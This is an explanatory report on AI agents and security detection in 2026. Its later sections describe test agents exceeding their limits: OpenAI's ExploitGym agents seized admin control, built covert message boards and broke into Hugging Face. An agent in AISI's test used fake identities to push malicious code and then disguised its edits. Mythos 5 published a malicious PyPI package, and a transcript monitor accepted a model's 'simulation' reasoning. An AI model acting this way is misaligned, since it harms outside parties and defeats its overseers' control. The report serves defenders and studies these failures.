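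Losing even an imperfect sign matters because defenders rely heavily on behaviour. According to The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, CrowdStrike found that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as attackers used stolen logins and trusted tools instead. A scanner that looks for malicious files finds little in such an attack.

Codex may not have had permission to keep trying the download, even though the destination was safe. A developer who asks for Python has not necessarily agreed to let an agent work around the company's security software, and may not have the authority to agree to that.

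### How many of the alarms matter

Intezer, a security company that investigates alerts automatically, has published some of the rates missing from Sophos's study. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from many organisations and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) were related to AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise (legitimate activity that had set off a rule), 5.8% as genuine risks without a break-in, and 0.02%, or roughly 15 alerts, as real attacks.

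None of the confirmed attacks came from an organisation's own agent. Those Fishbein described were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait. With so few attacks in the data, a few misclassified alerts would greatly change the percentage. But even if the true number of attacks were ten times higher, only about one AI-related alert in 500 would be an attack.

An alert's severity was a poor guide to its importance. A single rule at one customer produced 55% of the alerts rated critical, because a developer's agent triggered it while setting up its working environment. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude Desktop set off ransomware alarms at several companies.

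"Harmless" is too simple a label for the rest, as the 5.8% classed as risks show. One agent that needed a single login from a Mac's password store copied every secret in the store to a temporary file. No attacker was involved, but another program could have read the file. Many of the other risks came from agents running with their permission prompts turned off. Fishbein thinks these cases deserve the most attention but tend to get lost among the false alarms.

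AI-related alerts are also increasing quickly. Fishbein reports that they grew 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026, but elsewhere in the same article gives the increase as 18-fold in six months. Growth at either rate would soon overwhelm a team that had planned for a constant number of alerts.

Agents have also made it less useful to ask the computer's owner what happened. Before people used agents, suspicious activity the owner knew nothing about usually suggested that an attacker controlled the machine. But an agent works under its user's account and may run commands the user never sees, so activity the owner truthfully denies could now come from either an attacker or an agent.

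### Telling an agent's activity from a person's

Analysts could judge these alarms more easily if they knew whether a person or an agent had set them off. Researchers have had some success telling the two apart, especially on websites. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The researchers then trained a classifier on how each visitor typed, scrolled and moved the mouse.

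The classifier distinguished people from agents, and the agents from one another, almost perfectly. The students typed more slowly and much less regularly than the agents, several of which pasted text or filled whole fields at once. Agents also tended to scroll in sudden jumps. Cloudflare, which many websites use to detect bots, detected only one of the seven agents. But the researchers tested the classifier on further visits by the same agents, and they warn that future agents may behave more like people.

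Patterns in encrypted network traffic can also help identify an agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) used them to determine which of 50 agents was running, with 86.7% accuracy. As the title suggests, an eavesdropper could use the same patterns to learn about an agent's user.

Working hours can also reveal an agent. Investigators interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) pointed to an agent that had been active on a code-hosting site for 56 hours without a break. They found such evidence useful but doubted it would remain so, because an operator can tell an agent to work only during office hours.

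On a company laptop, an agent has to be told apart from other software as well as from people. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain the difficulty with "behavioural twins", two programs that do the same things but contact different services. One might ask an AI model what to do next, while the other gets data from an ordinary website. They describe a program p by two sets of facts:

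x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the program's behaviour, such as which other programs it starts and when it connects to the internet. The second part, ι(p), is identity, which includes the names of the software and of the services it contacts. If programs a and b are twins, then β(a) = β(b). A detector f that uses only behaviour must therefore give the same answer for both:

f(a) = f(b)

If an AI agent and another program behave alike, a detector that relies only on behaviour either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program. Canale and Soulis tested this with three such pairs, and two simple behavioural rules flagged both programs in every pair. Their own detector, which also checks whether a program is contacting a known AI service, flagged only the agents. It found all 12 of their test agents in most runs and raised no false alarms on nine harmless workloads.

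This was a small test on one computer with artificial agents, and the researchers had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results from the same test. They accept that a more sophisticated behavioural detector might distinguish real agents from ordinary scripts, for example by their timing. Their proof covers only programs that behave identically.

Even perfect identification of an agent would not show whose instructions it was following. Claude Code contacts the same AI service whether it is working for the developer or carrying out an attacker's instructions hidden in a file. Canale and Soulis argue that a company should mainly ask whether a tool is authorised, but attackers have found ways to use authorised tools.

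### Attackers who use legitimate agents

On 17 February 2026, someone used a compromised publishing credential to release an update to Cline, an AI coding assistant. The update also installed OpenClaw, the agent from the Melbourne gym case. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the update had about 4,000 downloads in roughly eight hours, and that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations. At the time, nobody knew who was responsible or what they wanted.

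A researcher at the security company Endor Labs rated the impact as low, because OpenClaw is not malicious and the Cline update did not start OpenClaw's background service. A malware scanner would have had little basis for flagging OpenClaw, since many people install it on purpose. The update's release looked more suspicious. StepSecurity noticed that someone had published it manually from a user account instead of through Cline's normal automated process, and that it lacked the usual signed record of where the software came from.

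Other attackers have tried to steer agents that developers already had. In early 2026, a compromised version of an editor extension for Trivy, a security scanner, tried to run AI tools on the developer's computer. According to GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026), a public record of the malware, the extension prompted these tools to gather sensitive information and publish it online. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, advises users to remove the extension immediately. In an attack like this, a program that the developer installed and trusts reads the files.

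An agent can also let an attack in without receiving any hostile instructions. In March 2026, attackers published versions of LiteLLM containing malware. LiteLLM is a widely used tool for connecting software to AI models. The security company SentinelOne reports that Claude Code installed one of these versions during routine work at one customer, where the user had turned off its permission checks. SentinelOne's product stopped the package when it began to decode and run hidden code.

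SentinelOne's account is partly an advertisement, but it gives a good reason to keep some rules active for trusted agents. The rule that caught the malware did not depend on whether a person or an agent had installed the package.

### Misuse that looks normal in the logs

An attacker who uses an agent only for the kind of work it normally does may not set off any alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies raised this problem in their May 2026 guidance on agents for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and businesses. The guidance gives advice on agents' identities and logs, and also recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information.

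The guidance's scenario of a hijacked purchasing agent shows how an attacker could get this opportunity. To avoid delays, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start relying on the purchasing agent's decisions. An attacker who has taken over a minor tool then sends the purchasing agent carefully worded requests, and the agent approves payments that the attacker could not have approved directly.

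Security specialists call this a "confused deputy" attack, because someone with few rights misuses a trusted program that has more. The log correctly records that the purchasing agent approved each payment, which is its job, so a reviewer would see nothing wrong without knowing where the request came from. Unlike the agents in Sophos's study, which set off alarms during ordinary work, this agent would help a thief without triggering an alarm.

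The scenario is hypothetical, so it does not show how often such attacks happen. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that an attacker could use a compromised agent as an insider, taking data or disabling defences while the agent appears to work normally.

### Tuning a rule or letting it fire

When a rule raises false alarms, security teams can tune it to ignore known agents or keep it active for everyone. Sophos recommends tuning some rules but leaving others unchanged if they catch activity that is risky no matter who does it. The Hacker News divides the examples in more detail, listing repeated downloads and oddly formatted commands as activity to tune for and access to credentials as activity that should always raise an alert.

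| Action | Why a harmless agent might do it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a second download tool | The first attempt failed | Tune for known agents and reputable sources |
| Writing oddly formatted commands | The model often writes code that way | Tune for known agents |
| Reading or listing saved credentials | It needs to log in somewhere | Let the rule fire |
| Adding a script to the startup folder | The user wants a program to start automatically | Let the rule fire and ask the user |

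A tuned rule can check which agent started a program, which folder it is working in, or whether a download comes from a reputable source. Checking only the agent would be risky because it would exempt everything an attacker could get the agent to run, with the same drawbacks as the broad exemptions in SigmaHQ. Checking the source as well would have let Codex download Python without exempting everything else it did.

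However, a reputable source is not always safe. The attackers behind the LiteLLM malware published it through the genuine maintainer's account, so it would probably have passed a check of its source. A team that tunes its download rules therefore still needs rules that monitor what downloaded code does when it runs.

Letting a rule fire can also cause problems, especially if it blocks the action. A developer may lose an afternoon because an agent can't log in to a website. This seems acceptable for rules that protect credentials, since a stolen password can give an attacker access to much more than one computer. The developer can often give the agent a separate login for the job.

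Some cases remain unclear even after a thorough investigation. In July 2026 Elastic, another security company, examined a Mac laptop on which a Claude Code session had made a local program reachable from the internet. The session had also logged in to the program, collected spending figures from it and set the connection to restart automatically. Elastic could not tell from the records whether the user was setting up remote access to their own business dashboard or an intruder was at work.

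Elastic advises analysts to write down both explanations in such cases, and not to close an alert just because a trusted agent started the activity. A rule described by Elastic (2026) gives the highest severity, "critical", to existing alerts that involve an AI tool or a program it started, because someone may have hijacked the tool. If the proportions in Intezer's data held for these alerts, nearly all would be harmless, and analysts might soon stop treating critical alerts as urgent. Fishbein instead recommends tuning the noisiest old rules first.

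Fishbein also suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. This would keep the agent away from the user's passwords and make its actions easier to distinguish from the user's. But security software on the main system may not detect what happens inside. When Canale and Soulis ran a test agent in a Linux environment within Windows, their detector missed it. A company that isolates its agents would therefore also need to monitor them inside the isolated environment.

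## AI products that hide components or pass as human

Some approved AI products hide components or pass as human. Perplexity's Comet browser left two of its components out of the panel where users manage extensions, and to online shops it looks like an ordinary browser used by a person. Anthropic's Claude Code had a mode that hid signs of AI from other programmers when Anthropic staff worked on public software projects. Unlike Sony BMG's XCP, neither product altered what the operating system reported, so an administrator could still have found their files and processes with ordinary tools.

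### Comet's missing extensions

Perplexity, an AI search company, released the Comet browser in July 2025. Its agent can buy things and do other tasks on websites for the user. According to the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry, the browser changes tint while the agent is active, a sidebar shows the agent's actions, and the user can stop the agent at any time.

The software behind those actions was harder to find. Comet can run extensions, small programs that add features to a browser, and lists them in a panel. In November 2025 the security company SquareX reported that two built-in extensions did not appear in the panel and that users could not disable them. According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, Comet Analytics collects browser data and monitors the other extension, Comet Agentic, which carries out the agent's actions.

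Comet Agentic could also run commands on the user's computer through an interface that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting AI systems to tools. Browsers normally block this to keep malicious websites away from the rest of the machine. Only pages on Perplexity's own domain could communicate with the extensions, and SquareX had no evidence that Perplexity was misusing the interface. Help Net Security's *Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks* explains that the researchers were concerned that someone who broke into Perplexity's systems could use the interface against Comet's users.

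In TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, a Perplexity spokesperson calls the report "entirely false". SquareX had demonstrated the danger by making Comet run ransomware, but Perplexity pointed out that a person first had to turn on a developer setting and load a malicious extension by hand. It also said that users set up any local tools themselves and must confirm later commands. SquareX replied that the manual step was only one way to carry out the attack, that it had installed no local tool, and that Comet had never asked for permission.

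The companies also disagreed about whether SquareX had reported the problem properly. SquareX said it had notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. According to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*, Perplexity said it could not open the report and that SquareX did not respond to its request for access.

After SquareX published its findings on 19 November, Perplexity released an update that disabled the interface, and the demonstration stopped working. Perplexity acknowledged the change and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". The update confirms that the interface existed and that Perplexity could turn it off remotely. It doesn't settle who was right about the danger, because a careful company might disable the interface even if the attack was unrealistic.

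Outside confirmation of the attack is weak. TechRadar reports that three external researchers reproduced it, according to SquareX, which sells browser security software. The AI Agent Index lists the hidden interface as an issue that others had reported. There is less dispute that the panel left the extensions out. In its quoted replies, Perplexity disputes the attack and the alleged lack of consent, but does not deny the omission.

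Those replies also give no reason for the omission. Perplexity may have wanted to stop people from disabling a component that the agent needs, much as Symantec hid Norton's folder so that people would not delete their backups. The panel could have served that purpose just as well by listing both extensions as built in, with an explanation of what they could do and a warning that switching off Comet Agentic would also switch off the agent.

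Comet comes close to Russinovich's definition of a rootkit, since an extensions panel is arguably an administrative tool. But the extensions were missing only from Comet's own panel, so a scanner like GhostBuster would have found nothing hidden. An investigator would have had to compare the panel with the browser's installed files to find them. SquareX's researchers could examine the extensions with the browser's own developer tools, whereas Russinovich had to disable a kernel driver before he could see Sony's files.

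### Claude Desktop's unrequested browser files

In April 2026 the privacy researcher Alexander Hanff found a settings file on his Mac that he had not knowingly installed. It came from Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop app, and specifies which program on the computer a browser should start when an extension requests it. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs spyware on macOS* (2026) reports that Hanff repeated the installation on a clean machine, where the app put the file in the folders of several browsers, including some that were not installed.

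Other users confirmed the finding, and the security company Antiy published its own analysis, *Risk Analysis of Unauthorized Pre-Configuration of High-Privilege Browser Communication Channels*. Some descriptions exaggerated the problem. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude Desktop Secretly Installs Browser Backdoor on macOS* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, treats the case as unauthorised control of people's browsers. eWeek's *Claude Desktop’s Silent Browser Link Sparks Privacy Concerns* is more careful, noting that the mechanism is not malicious in itself and that nobody has shown the extensions to be malicious.

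Claude Desktop was at fault for adding the file without asking, but it did not conceal it. Hanff came across the file while looking into something else. The file had no use in a particular browser until the user added Claude's extension there, so Anthropic could have waited until then and asked for permission to connect it to Claude Desktop.

### Claude Code's undercover mode

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. An update included a file that let people turn the scrambled program back into readable code. According to *Inside Claude Code*, this exposed more than 512,000 lines, and people had made over 40,000 copies by the time Anthropic withdrew it. People reading the code soon found a feature called "undercover mode".

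Undercover mode was for Anthropic employees using Claude Code on public software projects. Contributors to these projects submit each change with a short message explaining it, and the messages become part of the project's permanent history. According to Botcrawl, a technology site that examined a screenshot of the mode's instructions, the model had to leave out internal codenames, unreleased version numbers and the names of internal projects. It also had to leave out the name Claude Code, any mention of being an AI, and the lines that credit a co-author.

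A comment in the code says the mode "guards against model codename leaks", according to Tenki, a company that sells an AI code reviewer. Employees could force the mode on but not off. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code Source Code Leaked* (2026) also says it protects against accidentally revealing internal information. *Inside Claude Code* suggests it may have let Anthropic test unannounced models and work with unannounced partners. The leak disclosed some of the information the mode was protecting, including the codename Capybara.

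Ordinary customers were probably unaffected. WaveSpeed's *Claude Code Undercover Mode* found no evidence that the mode applied to them, and Tenki reports that the public release contained only an inactive remnant of it.

Critics mostly accepted that Anthropic could keep its codenames secret, but they objected that the same instructions hid the AI's part in the work. Maintainers, who decide whether a project accepts a change, would have had no sign that an AI had written it. WaveSpeed points out that many projects ask contributors to certify that they have the right to submit their code, and argues that removing all evidence of AI authorship conflicts with this practice.

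One commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News did not see what was new, since anyone could already use Claude Code without others knowing. This is a fair point, because maintainers could never safely assume that unlabelled code came from a person. But a programmer who leaves out the label can first check whether the project requires one, whereas undercover mode left it out automatically, whatever the project's rules were. An employee could presumably still have added a note by hand.

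The statement Anthropic gave for Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* attributes the leak to human error and does not mention the mode. The evidence for the mode's purpose is therefore the comment in the code and what outsiders inferred from the instructions. The instructions do not show how many public contributions the mode affected.

The mode could have protected the codenames without hiding the AI's involvement, by removing internal names and keeping a general line such as "written with an AI assistant". Outsiders would have learned only that someone at an AI company was using AI.

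Undercover mode hid no files or programs, and the contributions were public. Even so, maintainers would have found this omission harder to check than a rootkit, because they had only the code and the message, with no second listing to compare. Any record of how an employee produced a contribution would be on the employee's computer or with Anthropic.

### Why Comet looks like Chrome to Amazon

Every browser sends websites a short piece of text, called a user-agent string, that is supposed to identify it. Amazon says Comet sends the same string as Google Chrome. The requests also come from the user's own internet connection, so Amazon sees what looks like a customer shopping with Chrome, even when Comet's agent is choosing the products.

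Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarises Amazon's account of the dispute. A year earlier, Amazon had objected to a Perplexity feature that bought goods through Prime accounts managed by Perplexity, and Perplexity had agreed to stop using agents in the store unless the companies reached a deal. In August 2025, Amazon detected Perplexity's Comet agent and added a technical barrier to block it. Within 24 hours, according to Amazon, Perplexity released a version that got past the barrier.

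Amazon argues that an agent working inside a customer's private account creates new risks, and that the company cannot manage them if the agent "covertly poses as a human customer". For example, a product page could contain text that the agent mistakes for its user's instructions. Amazon also says that its engineers spent a lot of time working out how to tell Comet's traffic from that of ordinary customers. Amazon has to exclude ads shown to agents from its bills because advertisers pay for ads that people see.

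Perplexity replied that the lawsuit was really about advertising, which Comet's agent can ignore. It said Comet stores login details only on the user's device. On appeal, it argued that a person who visits Amazon with Comet is no different from one who uses Safari, and that nobody would say Apple was visiting Amazon. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* says Perplexity's position is that an agent has the same permissions as its user.

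Both companies' arguments have some merit. Amazon earned $17.7 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2025, which gives it a strong reason to want people to do their own shopping. But advertisers could fairly complain if Amazon charged them for ads shown to software.

### Whether the Chrome label is a lie

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, an essay by a former Mozilla developer, defends Comet's use of Chrome's user-agent string. Websites often use this string to decide which features to offer, and they may treat an unfamiliar browser badly even if it works well, so browser makers imitate one another. Vivaldi and Brave, two other browsers built on the same software as Chrome, use its string much of the time. Chrome's string includes "Mozilla" and "Safari" because some websites once looked for those names.

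This explains why Comet might not want to identify itself by name, but Amazon mainly wants to know whether a person or an agent is acting. When someone shops with Brave, the user-agent string may name the wrong browser, but a person is still clicking. With Comet, Amazon can't be sure of that. If compatibility were Perplexity's only concern, it could have kept Chrome's string and added a label to the agent's requests. Amazon says in its complaint that other browsers with agents use distinctive strings for this purpose.

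Perplexity had another reason not to label its agents, which was that Amazon had told it they were not welcome. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block them. An identifiable agent could therefore have served Comet's users on Amazon only with Amazon's permission. Sony BMG's XCP copy protection also depended on hiding, but it worked against the computer's owner, while Comet's agent works for its user and hides from Amazon.

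The Educated Guesswork essay argues that the user's wishes should decide the matter, because a browser is supposed to act for the person using it. A website that can insist on knowing which software its visitors use might next ban browsers that block advertisements. This is a good argument against letting websites choose people's browsers, but it is weaker against a simple label for agents, because a site can know that an agent is visiting without having a right to refuse it. In practice, however, a site can easily use the label to block the agent, as Amazon intended to do.

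### What the courts decided

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports that she barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

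On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the order. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works:

1. The user asks the agent to do something on Amazon, such as find a product.
2. Comet takes screenshots of what the browser is showing and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries out the instructions and communicates with Amazon.

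Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly. The CFAA punishes "whoever" enters a computer without authorisation, and the court held that "whoever" means a person. It called the agent "a tool, not a person" and concluded that the user was the one entering Amazon's site. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal charges.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had supported Perplexity in court, welcomed this as legally and technically correct. The Educated Guesswork essay, though sympathetic to Comet, finds the technical question less clear. Amazon's lawyer had argued that the agent stops if someone cuts its connection to Perplexity, so the user cannot be acting alone. The essay replies that the agent could keep working without the connection if Perplexity put a smaller model on the user's computer.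 But it adds that Perplexity can update the browser remotely, and that a company could in principle send an agent instructions unrelated to the user's request. Traffic from a user's computer is therefore poor evidence that the user is directing it.

The court limited its decision to the CFAA, the Californian law and the facts before it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open other legal claims and said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The law professor Eric Goldman says on the same page that courts may now have to examine how much each company helps its agents, and that users could face claims. The ruling therefore did not settle whether an agent should have to identify itself to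 a website.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September and left its August decision in place.

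Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, the evening before. Amazon had asked Meta to remove Amazon's store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can use stored details without seeing passwords. People who sent Muse to Amazon began seeing a notice about an "unauthorized AI agent", so Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits without the agent identifying itself.

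## How authorised agents that exceeded their limits were noticed in 2026

Amazon had to work out which of its visitors were agents. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had an easier starting point in 2026 because they were running the agents that caused trouble. Staff had given each agent its task, usually as part of a security test, and kept records of what it did. During this work, some agents reached outsiders' real systems, and the organisations took between a few days and several months to notice.

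Most of these tests were permissive because testers who want to know the most a model can do switch off safeguards that customers would have, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains for its own tests and AISI's. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would behave this way. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. The incidents are better evidence about detection, because the records show when each alarm went off and how people interpreted it.

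### The alert of 27 June

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in isolated environments but could install software from a shared internal service. During earlier work in late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent use this service to exchange messages with other agents, and had seen agents reach the internet without permission.

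On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network, as intruders often do to find machines to attack. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the agents were also using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders had correctly identified the source, and a test of hacking skills will produce activity that looks like hacking, but they had learned only who started the activity. Nobody had given the agents permission to turn the service into a message board, and some of them had gained administrator control of it the day before the alert. Elastic advises analysts not to close an alert just because a trusted agent started the activity, and that advice fits this case well. Stopping every hacking test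 that looked like hacking would have been unreasonable, but the responders could have asked whether this test required the activity they saw.

The agents stayed so active that the service stopped working late on 4 July. Monitoring raised another alert on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next they closed the weaknesses they had found, and the security evaluations resumed on 7 July.

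According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. The responders of 27 June had seen the board, but that information had not reached the leaders. The repairs dealt with flaws in the service and did not change the agents' behaviour. On 8 July agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again.

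OpenAI's later analysis suggests that closer monitoring would have helped on tasks that no model had ever solved and on longer runs. ExploitGym had 198 such unsolved tasks out of 898, and some of them may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer they were allowed to work on a task.

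### Two investigations of one intrusion

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents had inferred that it might hold solutions to their test. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days and announced it on 16 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system with flagging the intrusion by connecting several signals. The system uses a language model for triage, which means sorting the signals worth investigating from the daily noise. Combining signals can reduce the false alarms that Axelsson worried about. If a harmless machine shows each of two unrelated warning signs on one day in 1,000, it will show both on the same day only about once in a million days. Real warning signs are seldom completely unrelated, so the reduction is smaller in practice.

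Hugging Face then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend alerts had been slower.

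Hugging Face could tell from the records that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion, but not whose system it was. The activity came from many short-lived environments and passed through public services, so it did not lead directly back to an operator. The agents' behaviour was also little help, because classifiers that tell one agent from another learn from earlier examples, and outsiders had not been able to study the internal OpenAI prototype behind most of this activity.

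The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an authorised test, and nobody at OpenAI had intended the attack. Hugging Face reported the incident to the police and suggested that the model behind it was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were reasonable, but they wrongly assumed that someone had chosen to attack.

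The investigators first tried to analyse the records with commercial AI models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack material. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because, like behavioural rules, they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. It advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it, but says this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

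On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity connected with the shared service, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. These agents had been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion, but following up the alert led OpenAI to discover its role in that intrusion.

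On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. When they reported this, Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. As in cross-view detection, comparing two independent records linked the damage Hugging Face knew about to agents OpenAI could identify.

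OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July, 24 days after the alert that its staff had traced to an authorised test. It accepts that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

### Three days of activity at AISI

AISI found its incident a week later. It was running a "capture-the-flag" challenge, in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and did 122 runs with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

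Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under another identity.

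On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general network monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions at GitHub, the site where developers work on the project. Tor may have helped it do that, but it also made the traffic stand out to AISI. An ordinary connection to GitHub would probably have attracted no attention, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access.

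The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the agents had been active for up to three days. AISI says it had no system designed to monitor the evaluation in real time, which might have flagged or blocked the actions sooner. It had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were less capable and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough.

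Some of the fault lay in how AISI set up the test. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also exceeded the task's scope in runs where the instructions were sound, so this explains only part of the behaviour. AISI has not established when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

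One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts they could reuse. Later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents had cooperated in a similar way. A monitor that examines each run separately could easily miss this cooperation, since reading a public web page looks harmless unless one knows that another agent wrote it.

AISI found no harm in the outside world, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented harm. For example, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment. Neither that person nor the maintainer needed to know that an AI had written the code.

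### What Anthropic found in old transcripts

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the transcripts of its own security tests, although no alarm had alerted it to a problem. These transcripts record a model's reasoning, its actions and their results. On 23 July, the first day of the search, staff found signs that Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all of its security tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents, as described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

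The earliest incident dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the test environment, had left a connection open. The models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity.

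In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automatic security checks limited the damage by removing the package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of it only from its own search.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed were involved, about one in 23,500. At that rate, even a good automated search has to discard a great deal of harmless material and may discard something important with it. Anthropic reported on 9 September that its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluator. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

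In that run, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it could not complete the task. It tried to abort, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and it tried seven more times. Anyone watching live would have had eight chances to notice a problem before looking for signs of an intrusion.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is reassuring, but Claude would not have seen an incident if the first scan had missed its signs of internet access.

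### The monitor that accepted a model's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 to review transcripts after the event. On the transcript of the PyPI incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

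Removing the reasoning from every transcript would create a different problem. The same monitor would have caught the incident involving an internal research model, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it. A team could run the monitor with and without the reasoning and examine any transcript where the results differ widely.

In July, Anthropic's staff wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of a simulation, and described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September they withdrew this explanation, saying they should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what it believed.

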